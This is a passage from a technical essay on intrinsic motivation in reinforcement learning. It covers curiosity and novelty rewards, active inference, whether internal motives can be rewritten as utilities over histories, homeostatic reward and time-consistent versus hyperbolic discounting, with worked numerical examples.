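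Mutti and colleagues prove that the single-run version always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and uses memory, whereas a policy without memory is suboptimal if the best such policy has to randomise. However, finding the optimal policy with memory is NP-hard in general. For the average version, policies without memory are enough.

Which version is appropriate depends on how many runs matter. Suppose several robots each toss a coin to choose between always visiting A and always visiting B, and their designer pools their visits. The expected entropy is 0 for one robot, 0.5 bits for two and 0.78 for four, and approaches one bit as the number grows. The average version therefore suits a large group of robots, but a designer who has only one run should use the other. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, give an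 upper bound, proportional to 1/√n, on the loss from optimising the average version when there are only n runs. Ordinary rewards involve no such loss, because the expected sum of rewards equals the sum of the expected rewards.

Discovering diverse skills is also on their list of objectives for which the two versions differ. The agent receives a random skill number, 1 or 2, and should behave in a way that reveals which one. If skill 1 leads to room A and skill 2 to room B, the room reveals one bit about the skill, and so does the opposite assignment. But if the agent secretly tosses a coin to choose between the two assignments, the room reveals nothing. Mixing two policies worth one bit each gives a policy worth zero, so this motive is not an expected utility either.

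### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, combines a goal with a value for information. In the version that Levine presents, the goal is a probability distribution g over observations, which says what the agent would like to observe. For example, if g strongly favours feeling warm, a chill counts as "surprising" and the agent looks for shelter. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy, which amounts to maximising

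Σₜ E[log g(oₜ)] + Σₜ I(zₜ; oₜ)

where zₜ is the hidden state of the world at step t. The term I(zₜ; oₜ), called the mutual information, is how much the agent expects the observation to reveal about the hidden state. With logarithms to base 2, the agent would accept an observation half as probable under g in return for one more bit of information.

The second term is there partly to answer an old objection. If an agent only minimised the surprise of its observations under its own predictions, it would look for the most predictable place, such as a dark, quiet room. An agent that also has a goal and values information has reasons to leave.

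The first term is an expected utility, with the sum of log g(oₜ) as the utility of a history. The second is not, because it compares the agent's beliefs after the observation with a distribution that depends on the policy. Suppose the hidden state is the room the robot is in, and each observation shows which room that is. Under always A or always B, the robot's room is certain beforehand, so the observation reveals nothing. But if the robot tosses a coin to choose between the two policies, each room has a probability of ½ beforehand, and the formula assigns the observation one bit of information, even though the robot already knew how the coin landed.

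One can repair this by comparing the new belief with what the agent believed just before the observation, given everything it had seen and done. Levine notes that this belief does not depend on the policy, because the history already includes the actions. If b(h) is the belief about the hidden state after history h, the utility becomes

u(h) = Σₜ [log g(oₜ) + KL(b(hₜ) ‖ b(hₜ₋₁aₜ))]

where hₜ is the history up to step t and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The robot knows which room it has just entered, so it now gets no credit for seeing the room, however it chose. It still gets credit for discovering something it did not know, such as what is in a closed box.

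The repair assumes that the agent has a fixed model of the world and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Levine's agent may instead use an approximation, and its utility would then also depend on how it forms beliefs. The repair also weakens his claim that the value of information is a second kind of preference, which utility maximisers lack. They lack it if their utility concerns only what happens in the world, but a utility over histories can include a term for what the agent learns.

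### Information as an end and as a means

An agent with no such term may still pay for information. Suppose the robot can win ten coins by guessing whether the second coin is two-headed or two-tailed. Without seeing a flip, it can expect to win five coins on average, but after one flip it is certain to win ten. If its utility is its total number of coins, it should be willing to pay up to five to see the flip.

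Suppose there is another coin of the same kind but no bet on it. Seeing it flipped also gives one bit of information, which is worth nothing to a robot that cares only about money. A curious robot would still pay for it. One can therefore test for curiosity by checking whether an agent will pay for information that cannot affect any of its later choices. The example also shows that bits are a poor measure of how useful information is, since the first bit is worth five coins and the second is worth none.

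A perfect planner needs no curiosity to pursue a task, because it can work out in advance what each observation would let it do. Working this out takes a lot of computation, and Levine describes the information term in expected free energy as a substitute that takes less and looks only one step ahead. The drawback is that the agent will also collect information it has no use for.

Even a perfect planner can explore too little by an outsider's standards. Aslanides reports Orseau's theorem that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. In some environments, AIXI eventually stops exploring because it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains, and from then on its value stays ½ below the best possible. Its choices are optimal given its beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong, and AIXI never collects the evidence that would correct them.

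Tor Lattimore's BayesExp normally maximises expected reward, but when the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, it explores as KL-KSA does for a while. The threshold gradually falls to zero, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. With a suitable prior, its value approaches the best possible.

In one of Aslanides's experiments, agents searched a maze for a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. Two curiosity-driven agents, Shannon and Square, collected significantly more reward than an agent that used the same model but tried to maximise reward. Aslanides had no good explanation. The dispenser's randomness may partly explain the result, since it gives an agent that seeks surprise a reason to stay there. If so, the result was partly luck, because a random tile without a reward would have attracted these agents just as well.

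### Which motive builds the best world model?

A designer can also let an agent explore out of curiosity, without a task, and then use what it has learned. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 rewards for this purpose in the same system, DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains policies on imagined runs.

They divide the rewards into three families. The nine curiosity rewards are for prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress, which covers both surprise and estimates of information gain. The four entropy rewards are for reaching states unlike those the agent has usually visited. The eleven competency rewards are for actions or skills whose outcomes reliably differ. The intrinsic reward affects the world model only through the experience the agent collects, which makes the comparison fairly clean.

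Keller and colleagues combined the rewards with three ways of training the world model. One reconstructs each observation in full, and the other two work with compressed versions. In some tests, a policy trained entirely within the finished model was tested on a task without practicing it first. In others, the agent kept its model and stored experience but learned a new policy with some practice on the task.

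In 25 simulated movement tasks where the agent sensed its own joints, many of the rewards produced policies about as good as those trained on the task. Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools, was much harder. After five million steps of exploration, the agent with the best reward scored 51% as much as an agent trained on the game, and many entropy and competency rewards did no better than random actions.

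To compare the families, Keller and colleagues ranked all 24 rewards in six settings and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). They then averaged the scores of the best four rewards in each family, using the type of world model that suited the family best:

| Family | Rewards tested | Average rank score of the best four |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 9 | 83 |
| Entropy | 4 | 65 |
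| Competency | 11 | 53 |

The table favours the larger families because each score covers only a family's best four rewards. The entropy family has only four, so its score includes all of them, while the scores for the other two families leave out their weakest. Keller and colleagues chose the best four using the same results that the scores summarise. Four of the six settings also involve the same simulated walker. Competency came last despite having the most rewards to choose from, so its low score is harder to dismiss. In a separate comparison of gains after practice, the entropy reward Proto-RL did better (+25.8%) than any of the curiosity rewards listed with it.

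More elaborate rewards were often no better than simple ones. Plain prediction error produced an average gain of 17.7%, compared with 12.8% and 0.8% for two variants with specially learned features. Adding a second kind of novelty did help. The RND reward, which is high for states unlike any the agent has encountered across all its runs, produced a gain of 20.1%. Never Give Up, which multiplies the RND reward by a bonus for states unlike those earlier in the same run, produced a gain of 23.8%.

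Never Give Up also had the most striking single result. After exploring Craftax and then practising the game for 500,000 steps, the agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the first agent had also explored for five million steps, so it needed about 5.5 million in total. Exploring first therefore saves time only if the designer can reuse the model for several tasks, or if practice on the task requires far more resources than free exploration.

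None of these tests included a deliberate source of noise like the detuned television. Plain prediction error did well in them, but noise can keep this reward high, since an agent can never learn to predict a random picture.

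## Can every internal motive be rewritten as a function of the history?

Novelty bonuses depend on visit counts, while surprise and information gain depend on beliefs. The agent stores these counts and beliefs internally, but both result from what it has done and observed. If the history determines the agent's entire internal state, it also determines any reward calculated from that state, so every such motive would be a utility over histories. This argument holds under certain conditions, but it does not show that the agent maximises the resulting utility.

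### The argument

Let mₜ be the agent's complete internal state after step t. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) divides this state into parts such as memory, a model of the world, goals and internal rewards. The argument assumes that:

- the agent starts in a known state m₀
- a fixed rule F updates the state after each step, using the previous state, the latest action and the latest observation
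- the agent's random choices are fixed in advance or recorded in the history
- nothing else changes the state

In symbols,

mₜ = F(mₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ)

The state m₁ = F(m₀, a₁, o₁) therefore depends only on the first step, m₂ = F(m₁, a₂, o₂) depends only on the first two steps, and so on. If the agent calculates its reward at each step from its internal state, the history determines every reward and therefore their sum. With a novelty bonus, for example, F adds one to the count for the room the robot has just entered, and the reward is 1/√n, where n is the new count.

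Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, use the same reasoning to write every intrinsic reward as a function of the whole history. They note that not every function of the history can be written as an intrinsic reward, because a learning algorithm usually keeps only part of the history. For example, a robot that stores only visit counts cannot calculate a reward for alternating between rooms, because the counts do not include the order of its visits.

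The argument also does not show that the entropy of a policy's average state visits can be rewritten as a utility over histories, because the internal state in a single run does not determine that entropy.

### Hidden randomness and outside interference

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) gives the update rule an extra input for random numbers that the agent generates. If the history omits these numbers, the rewriting can fail. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before its only step, and the history doesn't record the result. The robot gets an internal reward of 1 for entering A after heads or B after tails, and 0 otherwise. A robot that always enters the rewarded room gets 1, while one that ignores the first coin and tosses a second to choose a room gets ½ on average. Both enter each room half the time, so every utility function over histories gives them the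 same expected value. Recording the first toss in the history solves the problem.

Computing speed can cause a similar problem. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes rewarding an agent for finding a shorter description of its past observations. In one version, a separate program searches for shorter descriptions while the agent acts, and rewards the agent whenever it finds one. On a faster computer, the same actions and observations could bring the reward sooner. The rule F must therefore specify how much computation happens at each step, or the history must include the timing.

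Outside interference breaks the argument more directly. If a technician resets one robot's visit counts overnight, that robot and another with the same actions and observations can receive different bonuses. We can add the reset to the history, but the history may then be visible only to the designer.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models an agent as a machine inside its environment, so its memory is part of the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a more extreme framework, due to Orseau and Ring, in which the environment may produce a new agent program at every step. The history is then the sequence of these programs, and utility is a function of it. Internal motives can still be rewritten as functions of the history, but only because the history now contains the agent's internals.

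### The same curiosity in different learners

Schmidhuber's reward also shows how much the rewritten utility depends on the learner. After each update, the reward is the number of bits the old compressor needs to encode the history so far, minus the number the new one needs.

Suppose two robots estimate the probability that a coin lands heads as (heads + k)/(flips + 2k), with a separate estimate for each coin. The quick learner has k = 1 and the slow learner has k = 10. Under an estimate p, each head takes −log₂ p bits to encode. When a new coin lands heads, the quick learner's estimate rises from ½ to ⅔, so encoding that head takes 0.58 bits instead of 1, and the robot's reward is the difference, 0.42.

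| Latest observation | Reward for the quick learner | Reward for the slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| First head from a new coin | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Tenth head in a row from the same coin | 0.12 | 0.25 |

After both robots have seen nine heads from one coin, a head from a new coin is the better continuation for the quick learner, and another head from the old coin is better for the slow learner. "Compression progress" is therefore a single utility over histories only when the designer specifies the learning rule and the starting state. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) also specifies any background knowledge the compressor starts with and the language in which it writes its descriptions.

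Agents with identical beliefs can have different motives to learn. Viteri and colleagues consider four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One option reveals all four at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. An agent rewarded for information gain prefers the first option, which provides four bits of information rather than three. Suppose instead that the reward at each step is the total absolute change in the probabilities of the 16 possibilities. Revealing all four bits at once then gives a reward of 1.875, while revealing three separately gives 1 each time, for a total of 3. An agent with this reward prefers the second option, even though it learns less.

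### A curious learner need not maximise its curiosity

Rewriting a motive as a function of the history assigns a number to each history, but it does not imply that the agent acts to maximize the expected value of that number.

Suppose the robot receives the novelty bonus and keeps a value estimate for each room, starting at 0. At each step it enters the room with the higher estimate, choosing A if they are equal, and then moves that room's estimate halfway towards the bonus it received. After the first visit to A, the estimate for A is 0.5 and the estimate for B is still 0. The estimate for A stays above 0 from then on, so the robot never visits B. Over three steps it collects 2.28, the lowest possible total, while visiting both rooms would bring 2.71.

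If both estimates start at 2 instead, the same robot visits both rooms and collects 2.71. The bonus, and therefore the rewritten utility, has not changed, so the difference comes entirely from the robot's starting estimates. Occasional random actions would also eventually take the robot with the original estimates into B.

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes the general problem that the reward becomes associated with something the learner has already observed rather than with novelty itself. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) adds that the bonus for reaching a new area persists in the agent's value estimates after the area is no longer new. To maximise the rewritten utility, an agent would have to predict how its own learning will reduce its future bonuses. As Schmidhuber notes, traditional reinforcement-learning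 algorithms are not guaranteed to do this optimally.

Planning for what one will learn matters for ordinary rewards too. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal is worth 21. Going to a nearby bush costs 5, and there is a 10% chance that the bush has better food. Suppose that better food is worth 30 per meal, that the bush is otherwise empty, and that returning costs another 5. A caterpillar that compares average meals stays on the weed, since the bush offers only 3 on average. A caterpillar that plans for what it will learn also considers that it can stay at the bush if there is food and return if there is none. Over a life of N steps, the trip has an expected total of 21.9N − 69.2, compared with 21N for staying on the weed, so the trip is worthwhile if the caterpillar lives at least 77 steps.

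One remedy is to show the agent the internal quantities that determine its bonus. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, add the visit counts to the agent's observed state. The bonus is then a fixed function of the state, and the agent can learn how its actions will change the bonus. In mazes without a goal, agents with the same bonus generally explored more when they could see the counts. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, three learning algorithms came close to the best possible performance only with the counts, including one whose memory could in principle have kept the counts itself.

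These results support the objection, since the bonus was the same and only the learner's information changed. But the counts also show the agent where it has been, which may be part of why they help.

Reward shaping guides learning even though it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Lidayan and colleagues extend it to scores of whole histories, with rewards of the form

γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

where φ is a score for each finite history and γ is the discount factor. Over an endless life with γ below 1 and a bounded φ, the discounted sum is −φ(h₀), whatever the agent does. In one experiment, they trained agents to choose between two slot-machine arms that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. When φ was the number of pulls of the first arm to pay out, the reward sped up training, and the agents still converged on the best strategy. When the training process used that number directly as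 a reward, the agents stuck too often with the first arm that had paid.

Falling short of the rewritten utility is not always a failure. Viteri and colleagues study the best policies for various intrinsic rewards, leaving aside whether a learner would find them. In one example, a machine's alarm may ring once, after an unknown delay. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to find out whether the alarm will ring, but doing so turns off a display of random digits and colours. Under one novelty bonus, every optimal policy over 64 steps or more skips the inspection, because the display keeps producing observations that earn higher bonuses. An agent that was worse at maximising this bonus could inspect the machine and learn more about it.

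### Choosing goals by expected prediction error

Gershman's "subjective functions" concern agents that choose their own goals. He describes the choice as a decision problem with two levels. At the lower level, the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it is in its goal state. At the higher level, each action is the choice of a goal, and the state includes the agent's own internal state. A subjective function gives the value of choices at this level.

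If the agent chose goals by their expected reward, it would keep choosing the nearest one it could reach. Gershman instead uses the expected sum of discounted prediction errors. Let R(s) be the reward in state s under the current goal, and let V̂(s) be the agent's estimate of the discounted reward to come. The prediction error at step t is

δₜ = R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

It is positive when things turn out better than the agent estimated. The discounted sum is

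[R(s₀) + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)] + γ[R(s₁) + γV̂(s₂) − V̂(s₁)] + …

The later estimates cancel. If V̂ is bounded, only the discounted rewards and the first estimate remain, so the expected sum is

U = V − V̂

where V is the true expected discounted reward and both terms refer to the starting state. A maze that the agent has mastered might have V = V̂ = 0.9, which gives U = 0. An impossible maze has V = V̂ = 0 and also gives U = 0. A new maze with V = 0.6 and V̂ = 0.2 gives U = 0.4, so the agent chooses it. As the agent learns the new maze, V̂ rises and the goal loses its appeal.

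Each prediction error is the ordinary reward plus a reward of the form that Lidayan and colleagues study, with V̂ in place of φ. Subtracting V̂(s₀) does not change which policy is best for a fixed goal, so it matters only when the agent compares goals.

The cancellation requires V̂ to stay fixed while the agent adds up the errors. If the estimates change from V̂ₜ₋₁ to V̂ₜ between two steps, an extra term remains:

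γᵗ[V̂ₜ₋₁(sₜ) − V̂ₜ(sₜ)]

If V̂ could change quickly, an agent could gain by reaching a state it rates highly and immediately lowering the rating. Gershman therefore assumes that V̂ is frozen or changes slowly during the calculation. It still has to change eventually, or the agent would never lose interest in a goal it had mastered.

The measure depends on the agent's own estimates, but this is compatible with the rewriting argument. For a particular learner, the history determines V̂ and therefore each prediction error. Different learners get different utilities, as the quick and slow learners did.

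Using U to choose a goal is harder than defining U, because the agent doesn't know V. If V̂ is its best estimate of V, it will estimate U as zero for every goal. It needs a separate way to predict on which goals it will do better than it now expects, perhaps from its progress on similar goals. Gershman accepts that the agent must anticipate its prediction errors, but he has not yet worked out a practical algorithm.

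He also argues that the measure is hard to game by self-deception. If the agent made every state rewarding, its estimates would catch up and U would fall to zero. If it slowed its learning to keep prediction errors large, it would obtain less reward. The argument is weaker against pessimism, because lowering every estimate by the same amount c raises U by c but leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so the agent can act as well as before. The estimates also take time to catch up with a newly invented reward, and U is high until they do. The measure is therefore safe only if the agent cannot easily influence its own estimates. Gershman suggests that people may differ in how susceptible they are to self-deception, depending on how much weight they give to prediction error relative to value.

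### What the two levels add

Gershman concedes that one can always combine the two levels into an ordinary decision problem by adding the goal and the agent's internal state to the state of the environment, but he sees a computational advantage in keeping them separate. With 100 locations and 100 possible goals, the combined problem has 10,000 states before counting the agent's estimates. An agent that has already chosen a goal can plan over only 100. It may persist with a bad goal, although persistence can help when many goals compete for attention or rewards are rare.

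His other reason is psychological. In experiments by Chu and Schulz, four- and five-year-olds told to fetch a pencil mostly took one within easy reach, while those invited to play preferred one they had to jump for. When a box of stickers was at the end of a spiral marked on the floor, children told to get the stickers walked straight to the box, while most of those told to play followed the spiral. Gershman concludes that people choose goals that can seem arbitrary and then pursue them efficiently. This fits the two-level model, but a single utility that values jumping during play would predict the same choices. Showing that the levels are separate would require other evidence, such as people persisting with a goal after a better one becomes available.

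### Hunger and the boundary of the agent

Hunger is an example of an internal state that can become part of the environment. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines an animal's "drive" as the distance between its bodily state and an ideal state, or setpoint. The reward for an outcome is how much it reduces the drive.

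Suppose the ideal blood-sugar level is 10 and the animal's level is 4, so its drive is 6. A meal that adds 3 reduces the drive to 3 and brings a reward of 3. If the level is 9, the same meal raises it to 12, so the drive increases from 1 to 2 and the reward is −1.

If the agent is the whole animal, blood sugar is part of its internal state. Blood sugar depends on its starting level, what the animal has eaten and how much energy the animal has used, so the reward for a meal depends on the history. We can instead define the agent as the part of the brain that selects actions. The rest of the body then belongs to the environment, blood sugar is something the agent observes, and the agent's actions are signals to the muscles. The reward depends only on the last two blood-sugar readings. If each observation includes the change since the previous reading, the reward is Markov.

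The choice of boundary also determines which events count as interference. If the agent is the whole animal, an infection that uses up blood sugar changes the agent's internal state in a way that the agent's previous actions and observations may not explain. With the narrower boundary, the infection is part of the environment and affects the readings.

The formalism gives no reason to prefer either boundary. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that agents and environments are symmetric, since each is a rule that produces signals in response to the signals exchanged so far. Swapping actions and observations turns any agent into an environment and vice versa.

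The narrower boundary suits Keramati and Gutkin's theory, in which the learner's state includes the body and the outside world. They use it to explain earlier experiments in which animals received daily ethanol injections after a distinctive cue. At first the ethanol lowered the animals' body temperature, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to respond to the cue before their temperature changed. In the model, the agent learns this response because it reduces the later deviation from the setpoint.

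Keramati and Gutkin also prove that maximising discounted reward is equivalent to minimising the discounted distance from the setpoint. If Dₜ is the drive at step t, the discounted sum of the reductions is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

For γ below 1, a larger total reward means a smaller discounted sum of drives. Without discounting, the total over a finite life depends only on the first and last drives, so an animal could starve for most of its life and lose no reward by it if it returned to its setpoint at the end. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount rewards to keep their bodies stable. Their conclusion holds only because the reward is a change in drive. An animal penalised for its current drive at every step would have a reason to stay near the setpoint even without discounting.

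The equivalence holds for any function D, so we cannot use it to infer which setpoints an animal has. As Hamidi and Deacon observe, homeostatic theories leave the origin of setpoints to evolution.

A designer can move visit counts and value estimates into the environment, as with blood sugar. If everything that changes inside the agent is moved there, the agent is only a fixed rule for choosing actions. All the agent's motives are then functions of what it observes, but the environment now contains its memory and beliefs.

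## Temporal discounting as a property of the task or of the agent

Discounting, like hunger, can come from inside the agent or outside it. An agent may be impatient, or it may think that a distant reward is less likely to arrive. A designer may care less about late results, or may care about them just as much but give the agent a short horizon because it performs better that way. These cases can lead to the same choice today but different choices next week.

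### Geometric, hyperbolic and general discounting

Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent ranks its plans by the expected value of

Σ d(k, t) × r(t), over all times t from k onwards

General discounting allows any weights that are never negative. Lattimore and Hutter compare several common schemes:

| Scheme | Weight d(k, t) | Weights at time 0 for rewards at times 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
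|---|---|---|
| Geometric (γ = 0.9) | γ^(t − k) | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 |
| Hyperbolic (κ = 1) | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 |
| Constant horizon (H = 2) | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Fixed lifetime (m = 3) | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Geometric discounting cuts a reward's weight by the same proportion for each extra day of delay. Under the hyperbolic scheme in the table, a one-day delay halves the weight of a reward available now but cuts the weight of a reward ten days away by only a twelfth, a pattern economists call diminishing impatience.

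### Weights that stay with the date and weights that restart

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, distinguished weighting a future pleasure by its calendar date from weighting it by its distance from the present. He might give champagne on 26 September more weight because it is his birthday, and that reason is as good in June as in August. He might also give it less weight because it is still months away, in which case its weight rises as the day approaches. Earlier theories had overlooked the difference because it has no effect while the present date stays fixed.

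Suppose an agent can have 50 coins on day 10 or 100 coins on day 13, and it weights each sum by 1/(1 + delay), with the delay in days. On day 0, the earlier sum is worth 50/11 ≈ 4.5 and the later one 100/14 ≈ 7.1, so the agent plans to wait. If it recalculates the delays each day, the two sums are worth the same on day 8. On day 10, the earlier sum is worth 50 and the later one 100/4 = 25, so the agent takes the 50 coins.

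If the agent instead keeps its day 0 weights, the weights for day 10 and day 13 remain 1/11 and 1/14. On day 10 the sums are still worth 4.5 and 7.1, so the agent waits. The formula is the same in both cases, so only the restarting causes the reversal.

Restarting geometric weights does not change which option is preferred. With a discount of 0.9 per day, the later sum is worth 72.9 on day 10, compared with 50 for the earlier one. On day 0 both values are multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, so the later sum is worth more on both days.

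### Which schemes are time consistent

Lattimore and Hutter call a scheme time consistent if, in every environment, the agent's earlier and later weights recommend the same action after each history. They prove that this holds if and only if, for each time k, there is a number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for all t from k onwards

Here time 1 is the agent's first step, and αₖ must be positive. The condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number cannot change which plan is best. It is also necessary, because if the ratio between the weights of two dates changes, the agent's preference between some pair of rewards on those dates will reverse. In the coin example, day 10 has 14/11 ≈ 1.3 times the weight of day 13 at the start, and 4 times its weight when day 10 arrives. The later sum is twice the earlier one, and 2 lies between 1.3 and 4, so the agent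 prefers the later sum at the start and the earlier one on day 10.

If the weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent scheme, as Strotz had already shown for continuous time. If the weights can also depend on the date, a designer can choose any list of them at the start, including hyperbolic weights or extra weight for particular dates, and the agent will be consistent as long as it keeps to the list. Fixed-lifetime discounting is consistent for this reason, but constant-horizon discounting is not, because its horizon moves forward with the agent.

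If the weights are fixed and the sum converges, the discounted return is a utility function over histories. An agent that restarts the weights each day, and whose preferences reverse as a result, needs a different utility function for each day. For example, its ranking of a history with 50 coins on day 10 and a history with 100 coins on day 13 reverses between day 0 and day 10, although the two complete histories are the same on both days. Adding the date to the observations would not help, since a complete history already shows when everything happened.

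Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss from inconsistent discounting by the differences between the weights that the agent uses at different times, so small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in a consistent scheme, do little damage. Large inconsistencies can be disastrous. In their example, collecting at step 1 gives a reward of ½, at step 2 ⅔, at step 3 ¾, and so on. An agent that cares only about the current step and the next one always prefers to collect at the next step, so it never collects. Unlike in the undiscounted waiting game, which had no best plan, the agent here has a best plan at every step but abandons it one step later.

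### Naive, committed and sophisticated agents

Strotz describes three ways a person with restarting weights may behave. A naive person makes the plan that looks best now and drops it when another looks better. In the coin example, this person intends to wait for 100 coins but then takes 50. Strotz calls such people "spendthrifts".

Someone who foresees the reversal may try to prevent it. On day 0, the agent would pay up to 2.6 coins (7.1 − 4.5) to make the later sum binding. Strotz interprets savings clubs with poor interest rates as commitments of this kind. He had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up. He thinks people would commit themselves more often if they were surer of what they will want and what opportunities they will have.

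If commitment is impossible, a sophisticated agent chooses the best plan among those it will carry out, which Strotz calls consistent planning. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and go on. At step 2, it can take 3 and stop, or take 1 and then receive 3 at step 3. At step 1, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights rewards at the remaining two steps by 3 and 1.

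| Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value of the rest at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | – |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

The naive agent continues, intending to get the sequence worth 9, but stops at step 2 and gets the one worth 5. The committed agent gets the sequence worth 9. The sophisticated agent knows it would stop at step 2, so it takes the 4 immediately, which is worth 8.

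One can find the sophisticated plan by treating the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) cites work on this approach going back to Strotz. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is a plan from which no player wants to deviate, but there may be more than one. In the game that gives rewards of ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, the agent with the two-step horizon has two such plans, collecting at odd steps or collecting at even steps. The player at step 1 can choose between them and prefers to wait for the ⅔.

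Sophisticated planning also differs from maximising under some other set of weights. Suppose that stopping at step 2 gives a reward of 1 instead of 3. The agent will now continue at step 2, so at step 1 it rejects the reward of 4 and gets the sequence 1, 1, 3. The change in the reward for stopping at step 2 has reversed its choice between 4 and this sequence, even though it stops at step 2 in neither case. No function of the reward sequence can represent both choices unless it rates the two sequences as equally good.

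All these comparisons measure success by the weights at step 1, which needs justification. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, and he doubts that respecting a person's own preferences has a clear meaning here. He tentatively suggests trusting people's decisions about how to divide things between future dates, as long as none of those dates is close. That would favour the 100 coins, but it is a judgement about which preferences deserve respect and does not follow from the theory of discounting.

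### Impatience or belief

A perfectly patient agent can make the same choices as an impatient one if it doubts that promised rewards will arrive. If an offer has a 10% chance of disappearing each day (its hazard rate), it has a 0.9ᵗ chance of lasting t days, so the agent weights delayed rewards geometrically.

Peter Sozou, an evolutionary theorist, proposed in 1998 that hyperbolic discounting results from not knowing the hazard rate. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, the agent averages the chance of survival, e^(−λt), over all the hazard rates λ that it considers possible. If it gives each rate a probability density of e^(−λ), the average is

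∫ e^(−λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + t), for λ from 0 to infinity

These are the weights in the coin example, so on day 0 this agent also values the two sums at 4.5 and 7.1. By day 10, the agent has evidence that the hazard is low, because under a high hazard the offers would probably have disappeared already. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the later offer lasts three more days, given that it has lasted ten, is (1/14)/(1/11) = 11/14. The later sum is now worth 78.6 and the earlier one 50, so the agent still waits.

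| Agent | Day 0: 50 on day 10, or 100 on day 13 | Day 10: the same offers | Day 10: new offers of 50 now, or 100 in three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights restart | 4.5, 7.1 | 50, 25 | 50, 25 |
| Weights stay as they were on day 0 | 4.5, 7.1 | 4.5, 7.1 | 4.5, 7.1 |
| Unknown hazard | 4.5, 7.1 | 50, 78.6 | 50, 25 |

The last entry assumes that the new offers have their own unknown hazard. For the old offers, Bayes' rule has multiplied both original values by 11, a rescaling that Lattimore and Hutter's theorem allows. This agent has a single utility over histories, the number of coins it receives, and its apparent impatience comes entirely from its beliefs.

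In *Diminishing Impatience*, Halevy (2005) proves more generally that if an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and its pure time preference depends only on the delay, it is time consistent exactly when that preference is geometric, whatever the hazard. Halevy also notes that all the experiments he knew of had asked people about near and distant rewards at a single point in time. The answers showed diminishing impatience, which an unknown hazard can explain, but did not show that anyone would later reverse a choice.

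Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, make a similar distinction between comparing two different problems and comparing the same problem on two dates. They conclude that Sozou's model cannot explain real reversals and instead predicts that people will become more determined to wait. Their own explanation relies on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, while crows may eat the fruit of both. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and either fruit may ripen early.

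Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and will be ripe by day 10, and the blackberries are worth 15 and will be ripe by day 20. Each earlier day has a 4% chance of being the day on which a given fruit ripens, and the hazard from the crows is 0.1 per day. On day 0, Dasgupta and Maskin's formula gives 4.7 for the raspberries and 5.6 for the blackberries. If neither fruit has ripened by day 9, the values are 9.1 and 7.8, and the bird should switch to the raspberries. The blackberries are now less likely to ripen early, and much of their initial value came from that chance.

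The bird reversed its preference because it received new information, so it was not being inconsistent. On day 0 it would have had no reason to prevent the switch. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals urges that suit such conditions but mislead them when the timing is certain.

They cite experiments in which pigeons chose between a small amount of food soon and a larger amount later, and could change their minds before the food came. Many of the pigeons that chose the larger amount switched to the smaller one. The pigeons could also peck a key, available only at the start, that removed the option to switch. Few used it often in early rounds, but many of the frequent switchers eventually learned to peck it and wait for the larger amount. Giving up a later choice is better evidence of inconsistent preferences than a reversal alone, because an agent that expects useful information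 would want to keep the choice open.

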